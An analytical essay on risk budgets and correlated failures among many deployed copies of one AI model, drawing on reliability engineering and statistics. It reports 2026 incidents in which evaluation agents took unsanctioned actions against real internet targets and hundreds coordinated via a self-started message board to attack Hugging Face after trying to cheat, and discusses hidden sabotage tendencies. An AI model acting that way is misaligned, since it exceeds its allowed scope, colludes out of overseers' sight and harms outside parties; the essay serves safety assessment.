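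A regulator could avoid this by setting one total for the whole industry, but it would then have to divide that total among companies. The FAA listed the difficulties of doing this for falling satellites. Regulators could give out an annual budget to whoever applied first, or split it equally, in which case everyone would have to apply at the start of the year. They could also use a rolling average. They would have to decide whether to count a satellite in the year it launched or the year it was likely to fall, though the year of the fall can be very uncertain.

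AI copies start and stop all the time, so the number running at any moment may be far smaller than the number that run during the window the budget covers. The FCC faced a milder version of this problem, because operators replace old satellites and may launch many more over a 15-year licence than they have in orbit at once. A developer that publishes a model's weights may not know how many copies exist. It can still test how often a copy fails, but it can't set a target for each copy by dividing the total budget by the number of copies.

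### Who bears the risk

A fixed rate makes the most sense when the people at risk are the people using the system. Suppose one copy manages a customer's accounts and can lose only that customer's money. The customer's risk doesn't depend on how many copies serve other people, just as a passenger's risk doesn't depend on how many other planes are flying. The same limit on each copy therefore gives every customer the same protection as the deployment grows to serve more people.

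Bystanders need a limit on the total risk from all the copies that could harm them. For someone who lives beside a chemical works, those are the copies controlling the works. For potential victims of an engineered pandemic, they include every copy of every model that could help cause one. These people may never have used an AI system, and a low failure rate per copy does little to protect them if the number of copies keeps growing.

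A cap on the risk to each bystander would let the deployment keep growing until large disasters were common. A 0.1% chance per window of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, who could be anywhere in the world, adds only about 1 in 8 billion to each person's risk of death. With a million copies at a fixed rate, it would add about 1 in 80 million, which is still tiny. Keeping such disasters rare requires a limit on the probability of the disaster itself.

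When a disaster would kill everyone, each person's risk is the same as the total risk. A 0.1% chance of human extinction is therefore a 0.1% chance of death for every person alive, and no one can dismiss it as a small individual risk like the one from falling satellites.

### Whether benefits grow as fast as risk

The cost-benefit test favours a fixed rate if we assume that a second copy doubles the benefit as well as the expected harm. That is reasonable for flights, since an extra plane usually carries people who want to travel. It may not hold for AI copies, because a developer is likely to give the most valuable jobs to the first ones.

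Suppose a failure costs $10 billion and each copy has a 1 in 10 million chance of failing per window, so each copy adds $1,000 of expected loss. If the first 10,000 copies each produce $10,000 of benefit, they are worth running. But if the next 990,000 produce only $100 each, the million copies together produce $199 million of benefit and $1 billion of expected loss. The developer should stop at 10,000 copies, even though later copies are no more likely to fail than the first ones.

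Adding copies can also reduce risk elsewhere. If each new copy replaces a person or program that fails more often at the same job, the public becomes safer, and a fixed budget that counted only AI failures would block that improvement. A developer who makes this argument should show that the copies replace existing people or programs, because if they make the activity cheaper, the total amount of it may increase instead.

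Risk can grow faster than use when copies affect one another. The FAA reports 210 warnings in one week of 2014 about objects in orbit passing within 5 kilometres of each other, compared with roughly 60,000 such passes a week in August 2021. The figures come from different organisations and may not be comparable, but a steep rise would be expected because the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of objects. Ten thousand AI copies form about 50 million pairs, and a million copies form about 500 billion. If any two copies could exchange a message that led to serious harm, a failure rate measured in the smaller deployment would understate the rate in the larger one. A developer using a fixed rate would have to measure it again as the deployment grew.

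### Harm that can happen only once

After a plane crash, investigators can find the cause, engineers can fix it in every plane of the same type, and aviation continues. An accident rate makes sense in such an industry because there will be more flights to average over and more chances to improve.

The case for a fixed total is strongest for a harm that can happen only once, because it leaves no such chances. But the risk of that harm still adds up each time the developer renews the budget, so the limit has to cover the whole future rather than a single window.

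A developer could meet such a limit by shrinking the budget each time it renewed its safety argument. If it started with 0.1% and made each window's budget 10% smaller than the last, the budgets for all future windows would add up to 1%, however long it kept going:

0.1% + 0.09% + 0.081% + ... = 1%

If the number of copies stayed constant, each copy's target would tighten to 66% of its previous level every year. If the number of copies also doubled every year, the target would have to become about three times stricter each year. After five years, each copy would need to be roughly 260 times more reliable than at the start.

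Few developers could promise that much improvement in the model alone. They could instead slow the growth of the deployment, or let most of the new copies work only where they cannot cause the irreversible harm. If only 10,000 of the million copies had access to a laboratory or a power grid, the target for a harm that depends on that access would still be one 10,000th of the budget, and the developer could judge the other 990,000 by a fixed rate.

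## How far copies of one model fail together

Giving each copy an equal share of the risk budget is safe however the copies' failures are related. But it may be much stricter than necessary for a harm that occurs only when many copies fail together, such as a bank's collapse after a tenth of the copies corrupt its records on the same day. A developer who wants to tolerate more individual failures needs a reason to believe that they seldom coincide.

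### What copies have in common

Nuclear engineers look for groups of parts with a high potential to fail together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the parts in such a group are usually similar in purpose, manufacturer, maintenance and environment. Copies of one model are similar in most of these ways.

The copies all have the same weights, so a strange phrase that makes one copy ignore its safety rules will probably make the other 9,999 ignore theirs too, but only if they receive it.

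Copies can also fail together without sharing an input, because they share the same weights and the developer doesn't know what flaws training left in them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the model has a hidden tendency to sabotage its work. Either every copy has this tendency or none does, so the developer should expect either many failures or almost none, even if no two copies ever see the same text.

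Copies can also fail together because they share instructions. A developer often gives every copy the same standing instructions and tools, so a careless sentence in an update could mislead all of them within minutes. *Semantic Quorum Assurance*, a 2026 paper on language models that check each other's work, treats failures as potentially highly correlated whenever the checkers share a model family, an instruction template or a collection of reference documents, unless data justify a lower estimate.

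Copies can also face similar situations, as when Mohammadi's 50 purchasing agents all reacted to one price alert. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated three AI reviewers that approved actions by majority vote. When a fault corrupted evidence that all three relied on, they approved unsafe actions 97.3% of the time. Replacing them with three different models lowered the rate only to 96.8%, but having the reviewers get their evidence by separate routes lowered it to 6.7%. The simulation had the effect of bad evidence programmed in, so these numbers illustrate the mechanism and don't measure how real reviewers behave. They do suggest that a developer who worries only about shared weights could overlook a shared source of information.

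Finally, copies that can exchange messages can cause each other's failures. Suppose each failure directly causes R more on average. If R is below 1, one initial failure results in an average of 1/(1 - R) failures, including the first, which is two when R is 0.5 and ten when R is 0.9. If R is above 1, failures can spread to a large part of the group. Testing copies in isolation can't measure R and will underestimate how often each copy fails once the copies are in contact.

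### What makes copies differ

A language model usually picks each word at random, favouring the likelier ones, so two copies with identical input can respond differently. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) examined how much this randomness makes results differ between repeated attempts at the same problem. It used correlation, which is 0 if two attempts succeed or fail independently and 1 if they always have the same result. Across 500 maths problems, attempts by a small Llama model had a correlation of about 0.4, nearly all of it because some problems were harder than others. The model's success rate on a given problem hardly changed between sessions, and the correlation left after accounting for difficulty was only 0.0007.

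Random sampling therefore limits how many copies fail together when an input is only slightly dangerous. If an input gives each copy a 1% chance of failing, 10,000 copies that receive it will produce about 100 failures and almost never 1,000. If the chance is 99%, nearly all of the copies will fail despite the random sampling.

Sampling a model many times also produces limited variety. For a typical problem in Bay and Yearick's data, 256 answers were only as varied as a set of 13 different answers, each equally common. At least one answer was correct for 88% of the problems, but the most common answer was correct for only 45%. If a developer had copies vote on each problem, the result would be wrong more than half the time, however many copies voted.

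Different tasks and contexts more reliably keep copies from failing together. A forged invoice can mislead only the copies that handle invoices. A copy that has worked on one project for a week has a history that no other copy shares, so a message that misleads it may not mislead another. This protection weakens when the copies consult the same website or when one customer gives thousands of them nearly identical jobs.

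### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers have a simple way to combine shared and separate causes of failure. Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that common-cause failures matter to engineers because they can defeat redundancy. A backup is no use if whatever disables the main part also disables the backup. The nuclear industry led this work, starting with an American reactor safety study in 1975.

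The simplest model, the beta-factor model, uses one number, β, for the share of a component's failures that comes from common causes. ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* attributes the rest to random failures of the individual component. The model also assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's *Beta Factor Model* makes explicit. If each copy fails with probability q over the deployment window, then:

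- all the copies fail together with probability βq
- each copy fails separately with probability (1 - β)q

Suppose q is 1 in 1,000 and β is 10%. About nine of the 10,000 copies will fail separately in a typical window, and the chance that all of them will fail together is 1 in 10,000. If the copies were independent, that chance would be 1 in 10^30,000.

### Single-failure and joint-failure targets

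Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer first assess the harm each subsystem, such as an agent or the filter that monitors it, could cause on its own, and then the harm the subsystems could cause by interacting. The beta-factor model shows why the two assessments can lead to very different targets.

For a harm that any one copy can cause, both kinds of failure count. The chance of at least one failure is roughly βq + N(1 - β)q, and setting this equal to the budget B gives:

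q = B / (β + N(1 - β))

For a harm that requires many copies to fail, separate failures rarely add up to enough, so the common causes dominate. Their probability is βq, which gives:

q = B / β

The table applies both formulas to the 10,000 copies in the running example. The single-failure harm has the usual budget of 0.1%. The joint-failure harm requires at least 1,000 copies to fail in the same window and has a budget of one in a million. The first row assumes independent failures, so its joint-failure target comes from the binomial distribution instead.

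| Common-cause share (β) | Target per copy, single-failure harm | Target per copy, joint-failure harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 million | 8.6% |
| 1% | 1.01 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1.1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50% | 2 in 10 million | 1 in 500,000 |
| 90% | 10 in 10 million | 1 in 900,000 |
| 99% | 99 in 10 million | 1 in 990,000 |
| 100% | 10,000 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |

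In this model, β barely affects the single-failure target until it is close to 1. Even if half of a copy's failures come from common causes, the separate failures of 10,000 copies use up almost the whole budget. The target becomes ten times looser only when β reaches 90%.

The joint-failure target is very sensitive to small values of β. With independent copies, the target is a failure probability of 8.6%, which means an average of 860 failures per window. The number of failures is rarely far from this average, so the chance of reaching 1,000 is only about one in a million. If just 1% of each copy's failures come from a cause that hits all the copies, the target becomes 1 in 10,000, about 860 times stricter. Even a β of 0.01% would lower the target to 1%.

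The joint-failure formula also no longer depends on the number of copies. With a β of 1%, the target is 1 in 10,000 whether the developer runs 2,000 copies or a million. Adding copies doesn't make a shared cause of failure more likely, although it may make the resulting disaster larger.

A developer whose copies meet the single-failure target of 1 in 10 million doesn't need to know β, because that target also keeps the joint-failure harm within its budget under any pattern of failures. β matters for copies that can't do serious harm alone, such as those whose mistakes staff can normally correct. The developer might want to let these copies fail fairly often, which is safe only if β is very small.

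### When a common cause reaches only some copies

Assuming that a common cause hits every copy can make the joint-failure target too lenient, even though the assumption sounds pessimistic. Suppose all failures come from common causes, each of which disables 1,000 of the 10,000 copies at random. Any given copy fails in only a tenth of these events, so the events happen ten times as often as that copy fails. To keep the probability of such an event to 1 in a million, each copy's failure probability must be 1 in 10 million, which is ten times stricter than the target in the last row of the table.

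The beta-binomial model allows a common cause to affect any proportion of the copies. Each window has its own failure rate, drawn at random from a beta distribution (which has nothing to do with β), and the copies then fail independently at that rate. The rate might be close to zero in most windows and 30% in a bad one. The distribution has two parameters, a and b, which determine the average failure probability q and the correlation r between any two copies:

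q = a / (a + b)

r = 1 / (a + b + 1)

Researchers already use this distribution for repeated attempts by one model. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), for example, uses it to describe how a model's success rate varies from problem to problem.

When failures are rare, β in the beta-factor model nearly equals r, so we can compare the two models at the same correlation. This table uses the same harms and budgets as before.

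| Correlation | Model | Target per copy, single-failure harm | Target per copy, joint-failure harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Beta-factor | 1.01 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | Beta-binomial | 22 in 10 million | about 1 in 500 |
| 10% | Beta-factor | 1.1 in 10 million | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | Beta-binomial | 157 in 10 million | about 1 in 2.4 million |

A correlation of 10% means that when one copy fails, about 10% of the others fail too, on average. In the beta-factor model, there is a 10% chance that all the others fail and a 90% chance that hardly any do. In the beta-binomial model, the average comes mostly from windows in which a modest fraction of the copies fail. A tenth of the deployment is 1,000 copies, exactly enough to cause the joint-failure harm, so the beta-binomial target is much stricter than the beta-factor target. At a correlation of 1%, a typical bad window has about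 100 failures, far too few to cause that harm, and the beta-binomial target is looser.

The single-failure column also shows that β has little effect on that target because the beta-factor model treats most failures as separate. If failures nearly always come in clusters, even a low correlation would justify a looser target, but a developer that loosened its target and was wrong about the clusters would exceed its risk budget.

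Pairwise correlation is therefore not enough to set a joint-failure target, and there is some evidence that it misleads in practice. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined the answers of 67 models to 330 maths problems. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A statistical model fitted to how often pairs of models failed together predicted only 2.6%, even though it allowed for extra clustering of extreme cases. Because 17 is a small count, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8.1%, but the prediction is below even that range.

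The beta-binomial model doesn't always fit either. *PROBE* (2026) ran coding agents repeatedly to look for bugs and counted how many runs reported each one. A model in which every bug had the same chance of being reported fitted very badly. The beta-binomial fitted far better, but statistical tests still rejected it, because the agents kept finding both the same core of bugs and rare new ones. Failures could follow a similar pattern, with a few familiar causes and many unfamiliar ones, and a developer who had seen only the familiar ones might choose the wrong model.

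### Programs that people wrote separately

Software engineers once hoped to avoid shared failures by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote of the results. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment.

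Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million new test cases. Six programs never failed, and 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together in about 127 cases. This happened in 1,255 cases, and in two of them eight programs failed at once.

About 20% of all the failures happened in cases where at least one other program also failed, compared with roughly 1.3% if failures were independent. No case made all 27 programs fail. A strict beta-factor model, in which a common cause makes every program fail, would therefore describe these programs poorly, even though their failures were clearly related.

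The programmers shared mistakes because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true on a computer with limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to prevent such shared failures.

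Supporters of the voting method criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of inaccuracies. The two had already cautioned that their result might not extend beyond the one problem they used. The result still makes independent failure a poor default assumption for copies of one model, which have much more in common than the 27 students did.

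*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examined a similar question for programs written by language models. On one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of the failures had the same root cause, a reliance on general rules of thumb instead of reasoning about the structure of the input. One model had written 11 of the 34 programs. The paper found that shared faults tended to concentrate within particular models, which would be a bad sign for getting variety from copies of one model.

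### Errors that different models share

Researchers have gathered more data on errors that different models share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random guessing. On the larger leaderboard, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing.

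Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often in their errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for these similarities. A developer might therefore gain less from mixing models as models improve.

These figures measure whether two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both get the same problem wrong. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) comes closer to measuring how often that happens. It tested five models on 500 calculation problems and found correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65 between the models' results. The models often failed on the same problems, but no two had nearly identical results, and the paper suggests that combining them could make a system more robust.

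These numbers all compare different models, so none is an estimate of β for copies of one model. Copies working on the same problem also share the same weights, so their correlation is probably at least as high as that between different models. Copies working on different problems could have a much lower correlation.

### One model, run repeatedly

Running one model several times on the same task comes closer to measuring how copies fail together. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports five runs of an agent based on Anthropic's Sonnet model on each of 87 tasks. The agent succeeded in 19.3% of runs and failed all five runs on 63 tasks (72%). If every run had the same independent chance of failing, all five would fail on about 34% of tasks. The correlation between runs was 0.78.

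Models with similar average success rates can differ in how their failures are distributed across tasks. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 simulated aircraft emergencies, with three runs each. Qwen3.7-max and gemini-3.5-flash each succeeded in about 59% of runs. If those runs were independent, all three would succeed about 20% of the time, but qwen3.7-max succeeded in all three on 51% of the emergencies and gemini-3.5-flash on 43%.

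The type of task also affects how far copies fail together. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of variation in results that came from differences between tasks rather than between runs. That share was 50% to 71% on questions that required reasoning and retrieval, depending on the model, and 30% to 77% on tasks for agents.

High correlations are unsurprising in these experiments, because every run faces the same task, and a task too hard for one run is usually too hard for the next. The copies in the running example mostly do different things, which should make their failures less correlated. The experiments also count ordinary failures, such as a wrong answer or a skipped step in a cockpit procedure. Nobody knows whether a model's rare and dangerous failures are as strongly correlated.

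### Ten runs out of 122

Two incidents in July 2026 involved more dangerous behaviour. The first happened at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was testing how well models could solve a hacking exercise. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no evidence that they caused harm.

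| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

If the model's weights contribute to this behaviour, one would expect the actions to be concentrated in one model, as they were, but a comparison of seven models on a single exercise is limited evidence. AISI also says that the 19 actions "clustered into a few connected behaviours" and came mainly from one agent's sustained activity, so they were not separate events.

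Some runs also influenced others. One agent left public offers to collaborate, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. Treating the nine Mythos 5 runs as independent gives an estimated failure rate of 21%, but some of those runs might have stayed within bounds if the earlier agent had left nothing behind.

Other shared conditions may have contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the exercise without going beyond its intended scope. AISI had also given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It says it can't yet tell how likely this behaviour is elsewhere.

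### Seven hundred agents in one attack

The second incident was much larger. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in a hacking evaluation, and many of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes how participation spread.

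OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from each other, but on the evening of 8 July one of them started a shared message board. More than 50 agents joined within a few hours, and about 1,200 used the board over the next five days. By the afternoon of 11 July, roughly 700 agents were taking part in the attack. After the attack gathered pace, 533 agents were active on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. Participation fell on 12 July, after many runs had ended, including those of the main coordinators.

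The sources of dependence in this case were hard to separate. Most of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had been given a task that was unintentionally impossible, so they were in similar situations. The board then made one agent's discovery available to hundreds of others. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with a single coordinator. The evaluation also included more than one model, so identical weights can't fully explain the dependence.

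Communication appears to have made the largest difference to the scale of the attack. Almost all the agents that joined were in contact with others that had already joined. But the agents that found the board may have been more inclined to misbehave, since many were already trying to cheat. So if OpenAI had put all its agents in contact, the proportion that joined might have been lower than 90%.

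### Why neither incident gives a value for β

These counts are not enough to estimate β, which measures how much of a copy's failure probability comes from common causes. The proportion of agents that attacked depends on which agents one includes, since the 700 attackers were over half of those that used the board but at most a few per cent of those that OpenAI launched. Neither proportion is β, and to calculate it one would also need to know how often agents fail separately and how often such evaluations end without any incident.

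A more basic obstacle is that each incident is a single event. Suppose 860 of the 10,000 copies in the running example fail in one window. The copies might fail independently, each with an 8.6% chance, and then about the same number will fail in the next window. Or they might be almost perfectly reliable but have encountered a very rare common cause, and then there may be no failures for decades. One window isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, however many copies it contains, because the explanations differ in how much the number of failures varies from one window to the next.

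The incidents also became public because something went wrong, and they happened under unusual conditions. They are still evidence against assuming that β is negligible. If a developer allowed each copy a failure probability of several per cent because it expected failures to be unrelated, it would have to explain why its own copies couldn't influence each other in the same way.

### An experiment that could measure dependence

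A developer could estimate the correlation by running many groups of copies, say 1,000 groups of 100, all with the same weights. The copies in each group would share a set of conditions drawn from real use, such as one version of the instructions and one day's news and messages, and each group would have its own set. The copies within a group would do different tasks, as they do in the deployment, and no group could contact another.

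The developer would then count the failures in each group and see how much the counts varied. Bay and Yearick give the formula for the variance when a group has n copies, each copy fails with probability q, and any two copies have a correlation of r:

variance = nq(1 - q) × [1 + (n - 1)r]

With a failure probability of 1%, each group would have one failure on average. The variance in failures per group would be about 1 if the copies were independent and about 2 if the correlation were only 1%. A thousand groups would easily distinguish these two cases. The full set of counts would also help the developer choose between a beta-factor model and a beta-binomial one by showing whether bad groups tended to have a few failures or a hundred.

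The developer could separate the sources of dependence by repeating the experiment with one change at a time, such as giving copies within a group different instructions, letting them exchange messages, or using several models. It could also check whether the copies were making the same mistake. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) does this for pairs of different models by taking five answers from each and comparing every answer from one model with every answer from the other. Comparing a single model's answers with each other would extend the method to copies.

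Some causes that make copies fail together are too rare to appear in 1,000 groups. The developer could introduce such a cause deliberately, for instance by sending a misleading message to every copy in a group, and count how many fail. The developer would still need records from real use to estimate how often such messages arrive.

Serious failures are the hardest to study because they are rare. For a β of 1%, the joint-failure target is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. At that rate, the 100,000 copies in this experiment would produce only about ten failures, too few to show reliably whether they cluster. The developer would have to study milder, more frequent failures and assume that serious ones cluster in the same way. That assumption could be badly wrong if, for example, copies make small mistakes separately but attempt large-scale sabotage only when they can coordinate.

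## Whether a very low failure rate can be demonstrated

Very low failure rates are hard to measure, even for a single copy. Under the strictest targets, a copy that fails a hundred times too often will still almost never fail in a test, just like a copy that meets the target. The developer usually has to draw conclusions from a record with no failures.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 - p)^n, which is about 5% when np is 3. If the true failure rate were above 3/n, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in n trials. Such a record therefore supports a failure rate below 3/n with 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

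In the running example, the target is about 1.1 failures in 100 billion tasks. Dividing 3 by this rate gives the number of tasks needed without a failure, 270 billion. That is as much work as 3,000 whole deployments and would take 10,000 copies about 740 years.

Measuring by the copy or by the hour doesn't shorten the test. The target of 1 in 10 million per copy requires 30 million copies to each run for a full window without a failure, and the hourly target requires about 65 billion hours without one. Both again amount to 3,000 deployments. If a deployment has a risk budget of B and contains M units of any kind, each unit's target is B/M, so the test needs 3M/B units. That is 3/B deployments, or 3,000 for a budget of 0.1%. The number of copies doesn't affect this total either, because a larger deployment has a stricter target per task but completes proportionally more tasks per day.

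After one full window without a failure, the developer could claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below 1 in 30 million per task. At that rate, the next window would have three failures on average. If one failure occurred during the long test, the developer would need about 4,700 deployments with no further failures to support the same claim.

The test would also be expensive to run and hard to check. At one cent per task, 270 billion tasks would cost $2.7 billion. If an automatic checker wrongly flagged one harmless task in a million, people would have to investigate 270,000 false alarms. If the checker missed the real failures, the record would wrongly show none.

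### When many copies count as few trials

A developer with enough computers might try to avoid the wait by running 30 million copies at once for 90 days. This would work for failures with separate causes. But a shared cause, such as a misleading news story that every copy reads, either appears during those 90 days or doesn't, so the test is a single trial of that cause however many copies run.

The joint-failure harm in the previous section had a budget of one in a million per window. To demonstrate directly that the deployment meets this budget, the developer would need 3 million clean windows, or about 740,000 years. A shortcut is to test each copy's target instead. If the common-cause share were 1%, that target would be 1 in 10,000, and testing it would take 30,000 clean copies, or three deployments. This shortcut relies entirely on the 1% estimate, because three deployments contain only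 three trials of the common causes.

The developer can get more trials from the same number of copies by giving each group different conditions, as in the experiment for measuring dependence. But some conditions are hard to vary. For example, a model with a hidden tendency to misbehave only after a certain real event could pass every test run before that event.

### The limit that software engineers found

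Engineers who built flight-control software faced this problem decades ago, and two papers from 1993 are the standard references on it. The first, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 such systems at once would cut the average wait for a first failure to 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

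They also examined a possible shortcut, in which programmers fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. If that trend had continued, the program would have met the target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug would have taken about 340,000 years. An AI developer that finds jailbreaks and retrains its model faces the same difficulty, since each successful fix makes the next failure rarer and slower to find.

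Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing could be enough. They thought this exception was of little use for flight control, where the software handles ten or more inputs a second.

The second paper, *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), reaches a similar conclusion about a wider range of evidence, including the quality of the engineering. Combining several kinds of evidence raises the reliability that can be demonstrated, but not enough to establish a very low failure rate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical software, but also recognises that ultra-high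 reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

### How much prior evidence can help

The rule of three leaves out everything the developer knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation includes this knowledge by starting with a probability for each possible failure rate and updating these probabilities with the test results. But nobody has good grounds for a complete set of starting probabilities, and the answer depends heavily on them when few or no failures have been recorded.

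*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a more cautious method called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only what they can defend, such as 90% confidence that the system meets some engineering goal, and the lowest failure rate that is realistic. The method then uses the set of starting probabilities that fits those statements and leads to the least favourable conclusion. When there have been no failures, this worst case puts the remaining 10% on a failure rate just above the acceptable limit, because that is the unacceptable rate that is hardest to rule out.

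Their example is a self-driving car that should cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, who caused about 1.09 per 100 million miles in the United States in 2013. The engineering goal is a death rate 100 times lower. The table gives their results and the same calculation for the running example, where the goal is a failure rate 100 times lower than the target.

| Confidence before testing that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Deployments without a failure |
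|---|---|---|
| Not used (rule of three) | 275 million | 3,000 |
| 90% | 69 million | about 750 |
| 10% | 476 million | about 5,200 |

Strong prior evidence therefore shortens the test by a factor of four, which helps the car manufacturer much more than the AI developer. Even 750 deployments would take about 190 years. When the goal is far below the acceptable limit p, and the prior confidence in meeting it is θ, the number of clean trials needed for a 95% conclusion is approximately:

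ln[19(1 - θ)/θ] / p

If θ is 95%, no tests are needed, because the assessor was already as confident as the conclusion requires. So prior evidence can replace testing completely only if it justifies that confidence by itself.

For cars, Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from a simple backup system that brings the vehicle to a safe stop. Engineers can verify such a system by conventional methods and check how often similar systems turned out to be sound. An AI developer might reach 90% confidence in the same way for software that stops copies from connecting to a power grid. Doing so for the model's own judgment seems much harder, since there is no long record of similar models that proved safe. Without further prior evidence, the method also cannot support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, no matter how much failure-free testing is done.

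### Doubts about the safety argument itself

Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, gives a simple calculation of how doubt about an argument affects its conclusion. Suppose that 90% of new airliner types have an accident probability of at most 1 in 10 million per flight, as their makers claimed, but 10% turn out to have a probability of 1 in 100. Someone who boards a new type without knowing which kind it is accepts a risk of about 1 in 1,000:

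90% × 1/10,000,000 + 10% × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,000

One in 10 million is also the per-copy target in the running example. If a safety case is meant to show that this target is met, but has a 10% chance of being wrong in this way, the risk from each copy is 10,000 times the target. Almost all of that risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong, so lowering the claimed figure further would barely reduce it.

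If the developer can use a second argument to show that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 even if the main argument is wrong, the overall figure falls to about 1 in 100,000. Strigini points out that this backup evidence would be unnecessary if the main claim were certain, but regulators are right to want it.

Operation without failures also reduces the doubt, and *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) works out the mathematics. One clean window with 10,000 independent copies would practically rule out a failure probability of 1 in 100 per copy. However, copies with a probability of 1 in 100,000, which is 100 times the target, would have a 90% chance of producing the same clean window. Gross errors in a safety argument therefore show up quickly in operation, but smaller ones that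 still exceed the budget can take a very long time to appear.

### Forecasting from the most dangerous queries

The rule of three treats each safe answer as one success. But a query that produced a safe answer might have had a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one, and a developer who knew this would learn more from each test. Jones and colleagues build their forecasting method on this chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability. They use it to define three measures of the risk from a large number of queries:

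- **Worst-query risk** is the highest elicitation probability among the queries.
- **Behaviour frequency** is the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold.
- **Aggregate risk** is the chance that at least one query produces the behaviour when the model answers each query once.

Suppose one query in a batch of 1,000 has an elicitation probability of 20% and the rest have 0.01% each. The worst-query risk is 20%, and the behaviour frequency for a threshold of 10% is 1 in 1,000. The aggregate risk is about 28%, because the 999 safer queries add to the risk from the dangerous one. Of these three measures, aggregate risk is the one that corresponds to a budget for single-failure harm.

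The forecast uses extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. It has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each query in an evaluation set.
2. Convert it to a score, -log(-log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high.
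4. Extend the line to a much smaller fraction, such as 1 in 90,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line is an assumption about how the most extreme scores behave, and it holds for a large family of distributions. In an invented example, the most dangerous query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 6 in a million, and the most dangerous in 1,000 has 123 in a million. Extending the line gives about 1,200 in a million for the most dangerous query in 10,000 and about 6,000 in a million for the most dangerous in 100,000.

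To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, then compared their forecasts for the worst query with the results in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries. They measured errors in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low. The baseline in the table fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The last two rows show forecasts based on 1,000 queries.

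| Measure | Average error of the method | Average error of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 (a factor of 50) | 2.4 (a factor of 250) |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 (a factor of 6) | 4.04 (a factor of 11,000) |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 (a factor of 20) | 2.5 (a factor of 320) |

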